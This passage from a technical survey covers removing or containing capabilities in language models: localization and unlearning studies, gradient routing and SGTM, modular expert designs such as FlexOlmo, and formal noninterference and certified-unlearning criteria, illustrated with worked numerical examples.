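|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Skill | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | Skill | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER | Knowledge | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE | Knowledge | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Circuits for skills moved more than circuits for knowledge, and circuits moved even when the model could already do the task. On pronoun questions that the model answered perfectly before the extra training, the figures were 0.80 for attention and 0.89 for MLPs.

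On arithmetic, training only the 800 located components had no substantial advantage over training 800 random ones. An advantage appeared only when the set grew to between 3,000 and 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total, which is too many to tell us much about where the capability lies.

For unlearning, the located components did slightly better than random components on biology knowledge, with forgetting scores of 0.736 and 0.716. On pattern continuation, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. The paper argues that localization appears to work for unlearning mainly because researchers test it on knowledge, which moves less. That is plausible, but the differences are small and the comparison covers only one task of each kind.

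Developers usually train a language model further after its main training, for instance to follow instructions. A capability confined to θ_F beforehand might not be confined to it afterwards, so developers should test containment on the final model.

### When researchers know the location

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided the search problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained a model on retain data only, then on forget data while allowing changes only to a random 10% of its value vectors, which are MLP weights that many researchers think store facts. This guaranteed exclusivity, because everything the model learned from the forget data was in that 10% and the rest of the model was unchanged by the second round of training.

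They then applied four unlearning methods, restricting each to either the true 10% or a different random 10%. Using the true location did not make the methods significantly better at forgetting the target facts while keeping the others. With one method, NPO, the combined score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.619 with the true location and 0.625 with the wrong one.

In the second case the method changed none of the weights that had learned the facts in the forget data, yet the model scored as if it had forgotten them. This is much like the switch, except that the unlearning method created it. Successfully editing a region is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was there.

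Boglioni and colleagues got a more encouraging result by testing more than immediate outputs. They planted personal details of invented people in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, assigning each group of people its own 5% of the eligible parameters. In the smaller model, an unlearning method called SimNPO suppressed email addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given their true location. But SimNPO's changes matched that location barely better than chance, with a precision of 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The oracle's precision was 0.915.

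The difference mattered when the researchers trained the models further on other people's details. The oracle's model then leaked the fewest of the supposedly forgotten email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on numerical details such as phone numbers.

### Forcing a location during training

If a capability's location matters and ordinary training doesn't give it a clean one, we can impose one from the start. Ghosal and colleagues tried this on their repeated stories with a strict form of gradient routing. They divided the neurons in each MLP layer into memorization neurons and general neurons. In these layers, repeated stories could update only the memorization neurons, and all other stories could update only the general ones.

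Even with all its neurons in place, the model predicted new stories worse than a normally trained one, apparently because the general neurons could no longer learn from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorization neurons made its predictions even worse, and the damage from deleting them grew as training went on.

The second problem is surprising, since the general neurons had never trained on a repeated story. The proposed explanation is co-adaptation. Both groups of neurons contribute to every prediction, so the general neurons learn to rely on the memorization neurons' contribution.

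Suppose a network's prediction is w + v, where w is a retained weight and v a designated one, and both start at 0. Training on a forget example raises v to 0.5. Training on the retain examples, for which the right answer is 1, then raises w until w + v = 1, so w ends at 0.5. If the developer deletes v, the network predicts 0.5. A filtered network, in which v stayed at 0, would have learned w = 1 and would correctly predict 1.

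No forget example updated w, but the forget data still affected it. Anyone who knows that the right answer was 1 can work out v from w. In information-flow terms, high information has reached a low variable without any direct assignment.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer linear network. They compare the network after deletion with one that never saw the memorized example but saw everything else in the same order. For an input x, the two predictions differ by at least

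Nγ(1 − γ)^N c² ‖x‖

Here N is the number of training steps since the memorization neurons last changed, γ is the learning rate, c is a positive number that reflects how similar the training examples are, and ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector.

The paper says this predicts more co-adaptation with more training, but the formula supports that only for about the first 1/γ steps, after which the guaranteed minimum shrinks. With γ = 0.01, the part that depends on N is 0.09 after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.0004 after 1,000. The actual difference may not shrink, since it is permanent in the two-weight example.

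The alternative is the memorization sink. 70% of the MLP neurons were shared, so every story activated and trained them. The remaining 30% were sink neurons, and each story activated its own fixed selection of about a third of them. The shared neurons can then learn general skills from the repeated stories, and they can't come to depend on any particular sink neuron because most sink neurons are off at any given time.

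With the sinks deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. But some memorization remained, since its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly 0 to only about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorized stories and the loss on new ones. The shared neurons train on every story, so they can memorize some of the text too.

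## Three ways to state noninterference for a trained network

A noninterference test compares two runs that differ only in their high part. For a neural network, a run could mean answering a question or going through training, so a definition has to specify what changes between the runs and what the observer sees.

Let T be the training procedure. Its inputs are the retain data D_R, the forget data D_F and a random seed ω, which settles every random choice, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Its result is both sets of parameters:

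T(D_R, D_F, ω) = (θ_F, θ_R)

T_R means the θ_R part of this result, and f(x; θ_F, θ_R) is the model's output for input x. At least three different conditions could reasonably be called noninterference:

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Module noninterference | θ_F | Outputs on unrelated inputs |
| Input noninterference | A secret part of the input | The output |
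| Training noninterference | D_F | θ_R |

Containment depends on training noninterference. A model can satisfy either of the other two and still have all its virology knowledge in θ_R.

### Changing the module

Module noninterference requires that nothing in θ_F affect the answers to unrelated questions. If U is a set of such questions, about cookery for example, then for every x in U and any two settings θ_F and θ_F′,

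f(x; θ_F, θ_R) = f(x; θ_F′, θ_R)

This is an integrity condition, with the module as the untrusted part. It matters to the vetted laboratory, which wants a model that can answer virology questions without getting worse at everything else. The exact form is very strict, because "any two settings" includes a module whose weights are random. Many designs add the module's output to that of the retained layers, so to meet the exact form they would need a gate that shuts the module off for unrelated questions, such as those about cooking.

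Researchers usually compare a few settings instead. Roland and colleagues scaled one module's contribution from 0 to 1, which restored the module's capability without changing performance on general data. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) treats a related condition for hardware faults, which requires the outputs to stay within a safe region as long as each stored parameter drifts only within a small range.

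After ablation, θ_F is zero in every run, so the condition is trivially true. The switch network from the previous section can satisfy the condition even before ablation, provided that g affects only virology answers, even though its θ_R contains the entire table.

### Changing the input

Wurm defines noninterference for a finished network N whose inputs are partly public and partly secret. If x_P is the public part of the input x, the condition is that, for all inputs x and x′,

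x_P = x′_P implies N(x) = N(x′)

This is the two-run definition for programs, with the network as the program. One can check it by giving two copies of the network the same public input and separate secret inputs, then determining whether their outputs always agree. This is hard for large networks.

Suppose a clinic's network computes a risk score ReLU(2p + 0.001s) from a public test result p and a secret number s. If p is 1, the score is 2 when s is 0 and 2.001 when s is 1, so the network violates exact noninterference. Wurm calls the property "the wrong specification for a trained model" for this reason. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will depend on it slightly, usually too little to matter. Practitioners want a limit on how much the secret can change the output.

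The forget data don't appear in this definition, so the clinic's network could satisfy it by ignoring every secret input and still retain all its virology knowledge. Treating the virology question itself as the secret part of the input doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gives the same refusal to every such question would also satisfy the definition with its knowledge intact.

### Changing the forget data

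Training noninterference requires that, for any two sets of forget data and every seed,

T_R(D_R, D_F, ω) = T_R(D_R, D_F′, ω)

If D_F′ is empty, the right-hand side is the θ_R of the filtered model. The equation then means that ablating the full model produces exactly the filtered model, provided the developer also zeroes the filtered model's unused θ_F. An attacker who downloads and retrains the ablated model therefore can't get more out of it than out of the filtered model.

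The switch network fails this test because its θ_R contains a table that the filtered network lacks. The co-adapted network in the two-weight example also fails because the forget data changed w.

An empty D_F usually shortens the training run, which can change the learning rate at each retain step. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from 0.01 to 0, and the full run has 10 forget steps followed by 90 retain steps. The 45th retain step is then step 55 of 100, with a learning rate of 0.0045. In the filtered run it is step 45 of 90, with a learning rate of 0.005. The two runs therefore end with different retained parameters even if no forget example ever updates those parameters. Shuffling with the same seed may also put the retain examples in a different order when the forget examples are absent.

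This leak is harmless in itself, because knowing the size of the forget set doesn't help anyone learn virology, but it means the equation does not hold. A developer can fix it by giving θ_R its own step counter and random numbers, or by replacing each missing forget example with a blank step that changes nothing. The developer could instead compare only forget sets of equal size, which amounts to making the size public, but this gives up the direct comparison with the filtered model.

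Roland and colleagues keep the total amount of training fixed, so sampling the forget data more often means sampling the general data less often. In such a design, the forget data affect θ_R by displacing other examples.

### Training the retained parameters first

The simplest way to satisfy training noninterference exactly is to finish θ_R before using any forget data:

1. θ_R := train(D_R)
2. Freeze θ_R.
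3. θ_F := train(D_F, θ_R)

Information flows from θ_R to θ_F but never back. This follows from the order of the steps, so it can be established without inspecting the weights. It holds for any number of forget examples, because the first run ends before any are used.

The developer's decisions must also not depend on the forget data. Suppose a developer trains ten base models, adds a virology module to each, and keeps the base whose module works best. The forget data have then influenced θ_R through an implicit flow. A choice among ten models can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, which is far too little to contain much virology but still more than zero.

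Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built a system on this principle in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. They had in mind a company that trains a coding assistant on all its repositories, although each engineer may read only some of them. They divide the training data into security domains, such as one per repository, and give each user an access policy listing the permitted domains. Their model satisfies noninterference if, whenever two training sets contain the same data in a user's permitted domains, the models trained on them give that user the same distribution of outputs for every query.

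This definition is close to training noninterference, with the forbidden domains as D_F. The main difference is that the observer sees outputs rather than weights, because the company runs the model and keeps every module on its own servers.

The system starts with a frozen public model, GPT-2 or OPT. For each domain, it adds an expert made of adapters (small blocks of extra weights inside the model's layers) and trains only those adapters on the domain's data. For each query, a gate selects the most relevant permitted experts, three by default. Each expert predicts the next token, and the system averages the predictions, giving more weight to experts that have predicted the text well so far. If three experts gave the text so far probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

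The gate could leak information even if it only activates permitted experts. A gate trained on all the data could choose between two permitted experts using something it learned from forbidden data. The pairwise gate avoids this by comparing the query only with summaries of the permitted domains.

A faster gate first sorts all the domains into clusters, then searches only the nearest cluster. Forbidden domains therefore affect how the permitted ones are grouped, although Tiwari and colleagues recalculate the cluster centers from permitted domains for each query and conclude that nothing leaks. Suppose the permitted domains are at 0, 5 and 9 on a line. If a forbidden domain is at 10, the best two clusters (those with the smallest squared distances to their centers) group the permitted domain at 5 with the one at 0. If the forbidden domain is at 5, they group the permitted domain at 5 with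 the one at 9. For a query at 6, the gate picks the expert at 9 in the first case and the expert at 5 in the second. Because the forbidden data change the answer, this gate doesn't seem to satisfy the strict definition.

The evaluation used 50 Reddit communities and 79 code repositories, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss (lower is better). On the Reddit data, GPT-2's average perplexity was 55.5 before further training and 29.8 after ordinary training on all 50 communities without regard to access rights.

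| Model and data | Reduction in perplexity with all domains permitted | The same, with ordinary training on everything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Reddit | About 38% | 48% |
| OPT, code | 44–62%, depending on the language | About 75% |

With only one permitted Reddit domain, the average reduction was 11.5%. Latency rose by at most 1.9% and memory per processor by about 13%. These figures apply when three processors run the three experts in parallel, so the system needs roughly three times the computation of an ordinary model. Merging the experts' weights into a single set avoids the extra computation but lowers the best Reddit result from 38% to 29%.

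### Larger modular models

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a much larger model in *FlexOlmo*. They wanted to let organizations contribute to a language model without handing over their data, and to let them withdraw later. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, in which a router decides which of several parallel MLP blocks process each token.

The researchers first train a 7-billion-parameter public model on a trillion tokens. Each data owner then copies the model's MLP blocks and trains the copy as a new expert on 50 billion tokens of private data, alongside the original blocks, while the public model's weights stay frozen. The owner also trains one row of numbers for the router to control when the expert is used. Deleting an expert and its row should therefore remove all influence of that owner's data.

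Training each expert alongside the frozen original lets the experts work together even though they are never trained together. In a test with four datasets, the average score was 46.7 with this step and 38.8 without it. A mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Training the experts separately therefore had only a small disadvantage, at least at this scale.

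The complete model has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. It averaged 51.3 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. An optional final step, which adjusts all the router's rows together on public text, raised the complete model's average to 52.4. Shi and colleagues select this text with classifiers that find public documents resembling each owner's private data.

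The optional step breaks exact training noninterference. It uses only public documents, but private documents determine which ones, and those change the rows belonging to other experts. If an owner withdraws afterwards, deleting their expert and row doesn't undo these changes. A developer who needs an exact guarantee should either skip the step, which loses 1.1 points in this case, or repeat it without that owner's data.

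When the researchers removed the news expert, the score for writing news fell and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. They also tried to extract maths documents by giving models the first 32 tokens of each and checking whether the models reproduced the rest. FlexOlmo with its maths expert reproduced 0.7% of the documents. The public model reproduced 0.1% without ever having seen them, which is possible because some text is predictable enough for a model to complete.

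The separate module can be smaller than a full-size expert. *FlexMoRE* (2026) allows low-rank experts, which need far fewer parameters, alongside a frozen base. Roland and colleagues tested low-rank adapters on a frozen 800-million-parameter model trained only on general data. With every document labeled, the adapters, which keep the separation exact, matched data filtering about as closely as gradient routing did, with the same training compute. But the adapters interfered with one another. Virology performance fell when all four were active, while the gradient-routed modules could be combined without loss.

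Roland and colleagues warn that the test favored adapters because there was little specialized data to learn. An adapter may lack the capacity to learn a capability that takes a large share of training.

Freezing the base can also fail later in development. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. Keeping the shared layers frozen throughout made the experts substantially worse, perhaps because learning new behaviour requires changing attention as well as the MLP blocks.

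They therefore unfroze the shared layers in stages and let all of them change during reinforcement learning. Afterwards they averaged the experts' versions of the shared layers and trained the router on examples from every domain. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 scored by a model retrained on everything.

Averaging the experts' shared weights violates exact training noninterference. If the maths expert's training raised a shared weight by 0.1 and the other three experts' training left it unchanged, averaging the four versions leaves an increase of 0.025. Deleting the maths expert doesn't reverse that increase.

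*EMO* (2026) argues that predefined domains restrict what a model can learn, so it lets groups of experts form during training instead. This may produce a better general model, but it leaves a developer with no θ_F set aside for virology in advance and no guarantee about which parameters the forget data updated.

### When the retain data teach the capability

Training noninterference only compares the ablated model with the filtered model. It can't help if the filtered model already has the capability.

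In the *FlexOlmo* experiments, the public model scored 1.1 on a set of four coding benchmarks. Further training on code raised the score to 21.0, but further training on maths alone raised it to 15.8, presumably because some mathematical text includes programs. Suppose a developer tried to contain code-writing by putting the code data in a removable expert while keeping the maths data. Deleting the expert would remove all influence of the code data but could still leave most of the ability to write code.

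Tiwari and colleagues found something similar when they withheld the expert that best matched each query. With enough other experts available, the largest reduction in perplexity was only 8% smaller than before on the Reddit data and 4% smaller on Python. They rightly count this as a success because they want to protect the contents of particular documents while giving users the best model possible, but it would be a failure for a developer who wants to contain a capability.

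Mislabeled data cause the same problem. Roland and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels on only half the training data. Data filtering and the frozen-base method both treated unlabeled documents as general data, so the base model learned from unlabeled papers on virology and the other restricted subjects. Both methods ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects, compared with 0.60 for gradient routing. The frozen-base method satisfied training noninterference exactly for the labeled forget data, but it contained the capabilities less well than gradient routing, which lacks that guarantee.

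A full criterion for containment therefore needs three conditions:

1. **Independence:** T_R(D_R, D_F, ω) = T_R(D_R, ∅, ω) for every D_F and ω.
2. **Absence:** the filtered model lacks the capability.
3. **Presence:** the full model has the capability.

Each condition has precedents, but nobody appears to have published the combination, so it is a proposal rather than an established standard. No two of the conditions imply the third:

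| Case | Independence | Absence | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base trained first, virology only in the forget data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Code expert deleted, maths data retained | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developer discards the forget data | Yes | Yes | No |

Independence either holds or doesn't, but judging whether a capability is absent or present requires a test and a cutoff. If a filtered model scores 40% on a multiple-choice virology exam where guessing would give 25%, somebody has to decide whether that counts as lacking the capability. They should decide before seeing the ablated model's score, because otherwise they could move the cutoff to suit the result.

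The criterion is sufficient for containment but not necessary. In the two-weight example, the ablated network performs worse than the filtered one, so it may well have no more of the capability, but it still fails the independence condition. A developer might accept that failure, but would first need another argument that the difference in θ_R is harmless.

### Equal behaviour and equal distributions

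Exact equality of weights rejects some differences that don't matter, such as two hidden units in θ_R swapping places. A weaker condition compares only behaviour. For every input x,

f(x; 0, T_R(D_R, D_F, ω)) = f(x; 0, T_R(D_R, ∅, ω))

Requiring only equal behaviour allows the swap, but it also allows the switch network. It is therefore enough against someone who can only submit questions, but not against someone who has the weights.

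Probabilistic noninterference is another way to weaken the condition. It only requires θ_R to have the same distribution over random seeds with and without the forget data, rather than to match seed by seed.

Suppose the seed is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Training without the forget data sets a retained weight equal to the seed, and training with the forget data sets it to 1 minus the seed. The two weights differ for every seed, but each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who sees only the weight learns nothing about whether the developer used the forget data, but someone who also knows the seed can tell. A developer who relies on equal distributions should therefore keep the seed secret, or at least not publish the full training recipe along with it.

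### Approximate noninterference

Equal distributions are still a demanding standard, and certified unlearning replaces equality with closeness. Let P(S) be the probability that the ablated model's θ_R falls in the set S, and Q(S) the same for the filtered model. The two are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every S,

P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ and Q(S) ≤ e^ε P(S) + δ

Here ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes δ as an allowance for rare events that break the ε limit. If ε and δ are both 0, the distributions are equal, which *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls exact unlearning.

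S can be any set of weights, such as all those from which a particular attacker could restore virology within 50 training steps. If 1% of filtered models are in this set, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.001, then at most 1% × 1.649 + 0.1%, or about 1.75%, of ablated models are in it. The guarantee covers every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. However, it only limits the attacker's chances relative to those against a filtered model, so the absence condition is still necessary.

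Differential privacy uses the same inequalities, but it requires similar results from any two datasets that differ in one record, whereas unlearning compares two procedures with the same retain data. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows how much this difference matters for methods that add random noise to hide a record's influence.

Consider the median of the numbers 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one more number can move the median by at most 0.5. For the numbers 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, adding another 100 moves the median from 0 to 50. Differential privacy has to allow for this worst case whatever the actual data are. Unlearning only has to hide what was added to the retain data at hand. Both use noise with a standard deviation of

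(largest possible change ÷ ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is about 484 for differential privacy and 4.8 for unlearning. The drawback is that unlearning need not protect the retain data. That is acceptable for containment, because the developer does not want to keep those data from the public.

The size of the forget set is a more serious obstacle for methods whose guarantee comes from differential privacy. A guarantee for one record extends to a group, but ε grows with the size of the group. With an ε of 0.001 per document and 100,000 documents on virology, the group's ε is 100, and e¹⁰⁰ is too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. Tiwari and colleagues raise this objection to using differential privacy for whole domains. They propose ε-noninterference instead, which applies a single ε to all the forbidden domains together and has no δ. They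 leave designing a system that achieves it to future work.

Training a large network with any such guarantee is also difficult. If the seed is the only source of randomness in training, and the forget data shift θ_R to values that the filtered model never takes, the two distributions don't overlap and δ must be 1, however small the shift. Certified methods therefore add noise to the weights, and they require a bound on how far the forget data could have moved the weights.

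According to *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025), most proofs of this kind assume a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't meet this assumption. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes several extensions to deep networks, including noisy further training on the retain data. Heinzler and colleagues tested their method on handwritten-digit classifiers with 15 to 50 input features, which are much simpler than language models. Its accuracy was often close to that of retraining.

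An experiment can at least show that a claimed ε is too small. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) keeps the retain data fixed and randomly chooses which batches go into the forget set for each run. An auditor then looks at the unlearned model and guesses which batches were in the forget set. If there is one batch, a fair coin decides whether it is included, and δ = 0, the auditor can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. An auditor who is right 90% of the time has shown that ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

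With many batches, the auditor has to tell two nonempty forget sets apart, and the limit is looser. If each resulting model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from the filtered model, the two are only guaranteed to be (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable from each other. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, these two parameters are 1 and about 0.0026. An auditor who does no better than chance hasn't shown that ε is small, since a more skilled auditor might do better.

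## Gradient routing examined one flow at a time

A frozen base satisfies training noninterference because the developer finishes training θ_R before using any forget data. Gradient routing trains θ_F and θ_R together, and the type of each batch determines which of them may change, so the order of training does not guarantee noninterference. Establishing it requires finding every route by which forget data could reach θ_R and checking whether the method closes it.

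### The original method

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the idea as a change to backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works backward through the network. The gradient g(v) at a node v is a sum over the nodes u that v feeds into, and gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α chosen for the training example:

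g(v) = Σ α(v, u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v

If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks learning through that connection and a negative α reverses it. The forward pass stays the same.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers. For words typical of the forget stories, they set α to −0.75 for the original neurons in those layers. With that α, the weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.48 in the background section's example would have moved to 0.515 instead. After training, they deleted the added neurons and repaired the model with a few training steps on 64 retain stories.

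This method is far from noninterference. The forget stories directly train the original neurons to predict words like "tree" worse. They also train the last three layers as usual, and common words such as "the" have an α of 1 everywhere. Shilov and colleagues point out that forget data also update the neurons' outgoing weights, because the mask acts on the neurons' activations and backpropagation has already calculated the gradient of those weights by the time it reaches the mask.

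The results show some damage. Given an opening line about a big oak tree, a filtered model turned the tree into a character called Bob who goes to a store for thread. The ablated model continued the line with "So one day it got a yummy."

In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Ablating these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so it damaged the whole model. A useful difference appeared only after some retraining on both kinds of text, when the increases were 0.18 and 0.03. The original training had not required the remaining parameters to work without the ablated ones.

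### Three types of batch

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, closes most of these routes. θ_F consists of 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) in every layer. The training code treats each batch in one of three ways:

| Batch | θ_F in the forward pass | Updates θ_F? | Updates θ_R? |
|---|---|---|---|
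| Labeled forget | Active | Yes | No |
| Labeled retain | Set to zero | No | Yes |
| Unlabeled | Active | Yes | Yes |

For a labeled forget batch, training computes every gradient as usual and then sets those of θ_R to zero. Retain batches train θ_R to work without θ_F, which the original method did not do.

Unlabeled batches, which are meant for text a classifier is unsure about, make up most of the training. In the Wikipedia experiment, biology is 3.7% of the text, and a random 90% of the rest goes into the unlabeled set. θ_F is therefore active while θ_R learns from about 87% of the training text.

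This gives forget data an indirect route into θ_R. A labeled forget batch changes θ_F. On a later unlabeled batch, θ_F affects the model's prediction, and through it the error and the update to θ_R. The route exists even if every label is correct and the unlabeled set contains no biology. Any biology text in the unlabeled set also updates θ_R directly.

A commenter on the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* raised a different concern, that gradients flowing back through the designated weights would train earlier layers on the same material. SGTM prevents this for labeled forget batches by discarding the gradients of θ_R in every layer, but it could still happen with unlabeled batches.

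### Embeddings, optimizers and clipping

Several smaller routes depend on details that the papers leave to their appendices.

A language model's embeddings are lists of numbers that represent its tokens. SGTM normally counts them as part of θ_R, but in an experiment on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues let both languages update them because Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't. That model has 50,257 tokens with 512 numbers each, so embeddings make up 25.7 million of its 63.9 million parameters, or 40%. The labeled Spanish text directly updated this part of the network, and ablation left all of it in place. Both languages also updated the normalization layers, which rescale activations, but these contain far fewer parameters.

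The optimizer can carry information as well. With SGTM's settings, AdamW multiplies the old running average of gradients by 0.9 at every step. Suppose the average for a retained weight is 1 when a forget batch arrives. If one optimizer handles all the parameters and treats the masked gradient as an ordinary zero, the average falls to 0.9 and the weight still moves. The size of this movement depends on the number and timing of forget batches, but not on their content, so it can't teach the model any virology. Roland and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each set of parameters its own optimizer, an idea they credit to Shilov and colleagues.

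Gradient clipping may be a worse leak because it depends on content. To keep training stable, developers often shrink the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. If the limit is 1 and the gradients of θ_R and θ_F have lengths of 0.9 and 1.2, their combined length is √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5. Clipping them together shrinks the part for θ_R from 0.9 to 0.6, whereas clipping θ_R separately would leave it at 0.9. What θ_F has learned would then affect how fast θ_R learns. SGTM's published settings include no clipping. Roland and colleagues clip at 1, so their method has this leak if the limit applies to both parts together.

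A developer could close all of these smaller routes without changing the method much, but SGTM's main advantage depends on the route through unlabeled batches.

### A network with two parameters

Suppose a network predicts (r + f)x, where r is retained and f is designated. The loss is half the squared error, the learning rate is 0.1, and both parameters start at 0.

A labeled forget example has x = 1 and the right answer y = 1. The prediction is 0 and the error is −1, so f rises to 0.1 while r stays at 0. The same example then appears without a label. The prediction is now 0.1 and the error is −0.9, so r and f each rise by 0.09, and r ends at 0.09. Without the labeled example in the data, the error on the unlabeled one would have been −1, and r would have risen to 0.10.

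Noninterference fails because the labeled example changed r from 0.10 to 0.09. But this change helps containment, because the network now predicts 0.09 instead of 0.10 after ablation, which is slightly further from the right answer.

This is a small case of absorption, and the effect grows as f specializes. After n labeled examples, f is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and one unlabeled example then raises r by 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. If 10 labeled examples come first, r reaches 0.035, and if 20 come first, it reaches 0.012. The order matters because an unlabeled example that arrives before any labeled ones still raises r by the full 0.1.

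Now suppose the unlabeled example is general text with the same input but a different right answer, y = 0, as might happen with the word "virus" in an article about computers. With f at 0.1, the prediction is 0.1 too high, and training lowers r to −0.01. Without the labeled forget example, the prediction would have been correct and r would have stayed at 0.

| Unlabeled example | r with the labeled forget example first | r without it | Difference |
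|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 (forget data) | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| y = 0 (general data) | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |

The interference is the same in both rows. In general it equals −0.1 × f × x², which doesn't involve y. It helps when the unlabeled text teaches the capability and does harm when the text teaches something else, because θ_R then learns to correct for a module that the developer will delete.

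SGTM's retain batches partly undo this harm. If the y = 0 example arrives again with a retain label, the code sets f to zero for that step, the prediction is −0.01, and r moves back to −0.009. Each such step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so r approaches 0 without reaching it.

### Evidence for absorption

Cloud and colleagues proposed the general mechanism. Training on labeled examples creates features in θ_F that are useful beyond those examples. These features are also active on related unlabeled text, where they reduce the error and so leave the rest of the network less to learn from.

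In the two-parameter network, r and f always get equal updates from unlabeled examples, and only the smaller error protects r. In larger networks, activations also matter, because the gradient of a neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation. If Spanish text produces an activation of 1 in a designated neuron and 0.2 in a retained one, and the gradient at the layer's output is the same for both, the designated neuron's weight moves five times as far.

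Absorption can reach well beyond the labeled data. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of a model's internal activations. The tokens most closely aligned with this dimension after training included "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", although the researchers hadn't routed any of those.

The best evidence that θ_F has to be active on unlabeled text comes from a comparison with DEMix, an older design in which each story passes through either a forget expert or a retain expert, but not both. Cloud and colleagues left some forget stories unlabeled and treated them as retain data. If any forget stories were unlabeled, deleting DEMix's forget expert made the model better at forget stories, because the retain expert had learned from the unlabeled ones and from far more text overall. Under the same conditions, gradient routing removed more of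 the model's capability on forget stories than data filtering did. With half of the forget stories labeled, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* reports that forget loss rose by about 0.5 with gradient routing and 0.3 with filtering. However, gradient routing also made the model worse at retain stories.

The same post sensibly adds that θ_F must be large enough to hold the material. Otherwise the model will have to store some of it elsewhere.

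Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of their English and Spanish model. They turned off all the masks and measured the gradient from each test story relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in θ_F than English stories did, which supports absorption. In θ_R, Spanish gradients were only slightly smaller than English ones. This is weak evidence that θ_R learns less Spanish, the part of absorption that matters most to containment. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

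Their experiments with missing labels are more convincing. They trained the 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of stories, with Spanish as the forget data, and hid the labels of a chosen share of the Spanish stories. Before measuring the loss, they used text in both languages to fit an adjustment for each token, so that a model couldn't get a high loss just by giving every Spanish word a very low probability.

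With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, SGTM's loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. Filtering did worse because its model learned from the unlabeled Spanish stories. The tradeoff was that SGTM learned English less well, and its final loss only matched what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. SGTM kept its advantage on Spanish at every error rate tested. By the paper's estimate, 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens taught the ablated model about as much as one million would teach an ordinary one.

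Shilov and colleagues also varied how much English the classifier mislabeled as Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Filtering matched SGTM only when the classifier caught all the Spanish.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Real labels are messier than hidden ones because an article can cover more than its label suggests. A Wikipedia article on a drug, for example, may be labeled "medicine" but contain plenty of biology. Shilov and colleagues trained their Wikipedia model on 3.7 billion tokens and compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed articles labeled as biology, and the strict filter also removed those labeled as medicine, chemistry or earth science.

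The table gives each model's compute penalty, the share of its training compute that an unfiltered model could do without and still reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
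| SGTM, after ablation | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models do well on general subjects because they received the same amount of training, with more of it on those subjects. SGTM's general penalty of 5% (the paper also gives it as 6%) is therefore 15 to 20 points worse than filtering.

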